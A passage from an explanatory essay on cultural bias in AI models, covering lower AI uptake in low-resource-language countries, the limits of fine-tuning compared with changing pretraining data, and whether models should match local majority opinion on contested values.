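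Ordinary users also provide feedback, but they are not representative of the world's population. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Microsoft's usage data that 9.9% of working-age people in countries with a low-resource main language used AI tools in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that gap reflects differences in wealth, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, the researchers expected 12.1% of working-age people in the low-resource-language countries to be using AI, about 2 percentage points more than were. They describe the shortfall as about 20%, measured against the actual number of users. It is 17% of the expected number.

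The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%, and two of the three alternative methods gave results that weren't quite statistically significant. The classification of countries is also rough. It puts Nigeria in the high-resource group, presumably because of English, and Indonesia in the low-resource group, although Misra and colleagues themselves list Indonesian as a language with a moderate amount of text.

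If developers train on users' conversations and ratings, as the makers of some open datasets do, early adopters of AI will influence later models more than other people will, much as early internet users did through the web. The study doesn't show that this is happening. The imbalance is also far smaller than the early internet's. In 2000, people in high-income countries were about 22 times as likely as everyone else to be online, whereas the groups here differ by a factor of about two.

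### Changing the pretraining data instead

Fine-tuning seems better at changing which judgements a model expresses than at teaching it about a society that its pretraining data covers thinly. The ceiling of 79% in Arif and colleagues' experiment suggests this, though larger models or better examples might raise it. If a model lacks knowledge of a society, its developer probably needs more text from that society, and pretraining is the stage when a model can absorb a large amount of it.

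Rebalancing the existing web would not be enough. To give Tamil a share of Common Crawl in proportion to its speakers, a developer would have to repeat every Tamil page about 21 times, which would add no new opinions. Repetition would also give more weight to the few Tamil speakers who write public web pages, and their views may differ from those of other Tamil speakers. New text from books, radio transcripts or interviews could include more people's views, but someone would have to collect it.

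There is also no evidence yet of how much a new data mixture would change a model's values. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a general method for testing how pretraining data affects behaviour, in which researchers alter part of the data, retrain the model and compare the results. The studies of specific behaviours that it builds on examine how models learn facts. Changing only the last portion of pretraining is cheaper, and in the experiment by Lu and colleagues it was enough to affect a model's later safety training. But regional models made by training an English-heavy model further on local text may keep much of what the original had learned.

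### Should a model match local opinion?

Most of these remedies treat a closer match with a country's survey answers as an improvement, and there is a good case for that. People in Jordan did not choose to take advice from a model whose answers resemble a Finn's, and the companies that build such models are accountable to almost none of them. A model that is wrong about local opinion is also less useful to a Jordanian teacher, shopkeeper or pollster.

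The case against matching a model to local majority opinion is that majorities can be wrong, particularly about what other people should be allowed to do. In some of the countries in the World Values Survey, most people say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A model that adopted this view there would agree with most of its users and condemn some of the others, who may have few people they can safely ask. Even the researchers who measure the match don't always treat it as a goal, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* warns against reading survey answers as a social ideal.

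Nearly every government in the world, including Kenya's and Jordan's, has ratified the United Nations convention on women's rights, though the United States has not. This makes it hard to maintain, as a general objection, that equal rights are a Western value that American companies should not export. But the treaty leaves many questions open, such as how much say parents should have in a marriage, and on those a model has less reason to prefer a Finnish answer to a Jordanian one.

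The result also depends on whether a model is trained towards the majority, the average or the full range of opinion. On the question about wife-beating described earlier, the most common answer worldwide was "never", and Kenyans' higher average reflects wide disagreement, with a standard deviation of almost 3 on the ten-point scale. A model that always answers "never" gives the most common answer but misses the average, while one that answers "3" matches the average but expresses a view that few Kenyans may hold.

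The right choice depends on the task. Someone who asks what Kenyans think about domestic violence needs the full range of opinion, including views a developer finds repugnant. A woman who asks whether her husband was justified in hitting her is not asking what other people think, and a model should not soften its answer because of where she lives. Most everyday questions, such as when to open a present or how to decline an invitation, don't affect anyone's rights, and for those local custom is usually the better guide.
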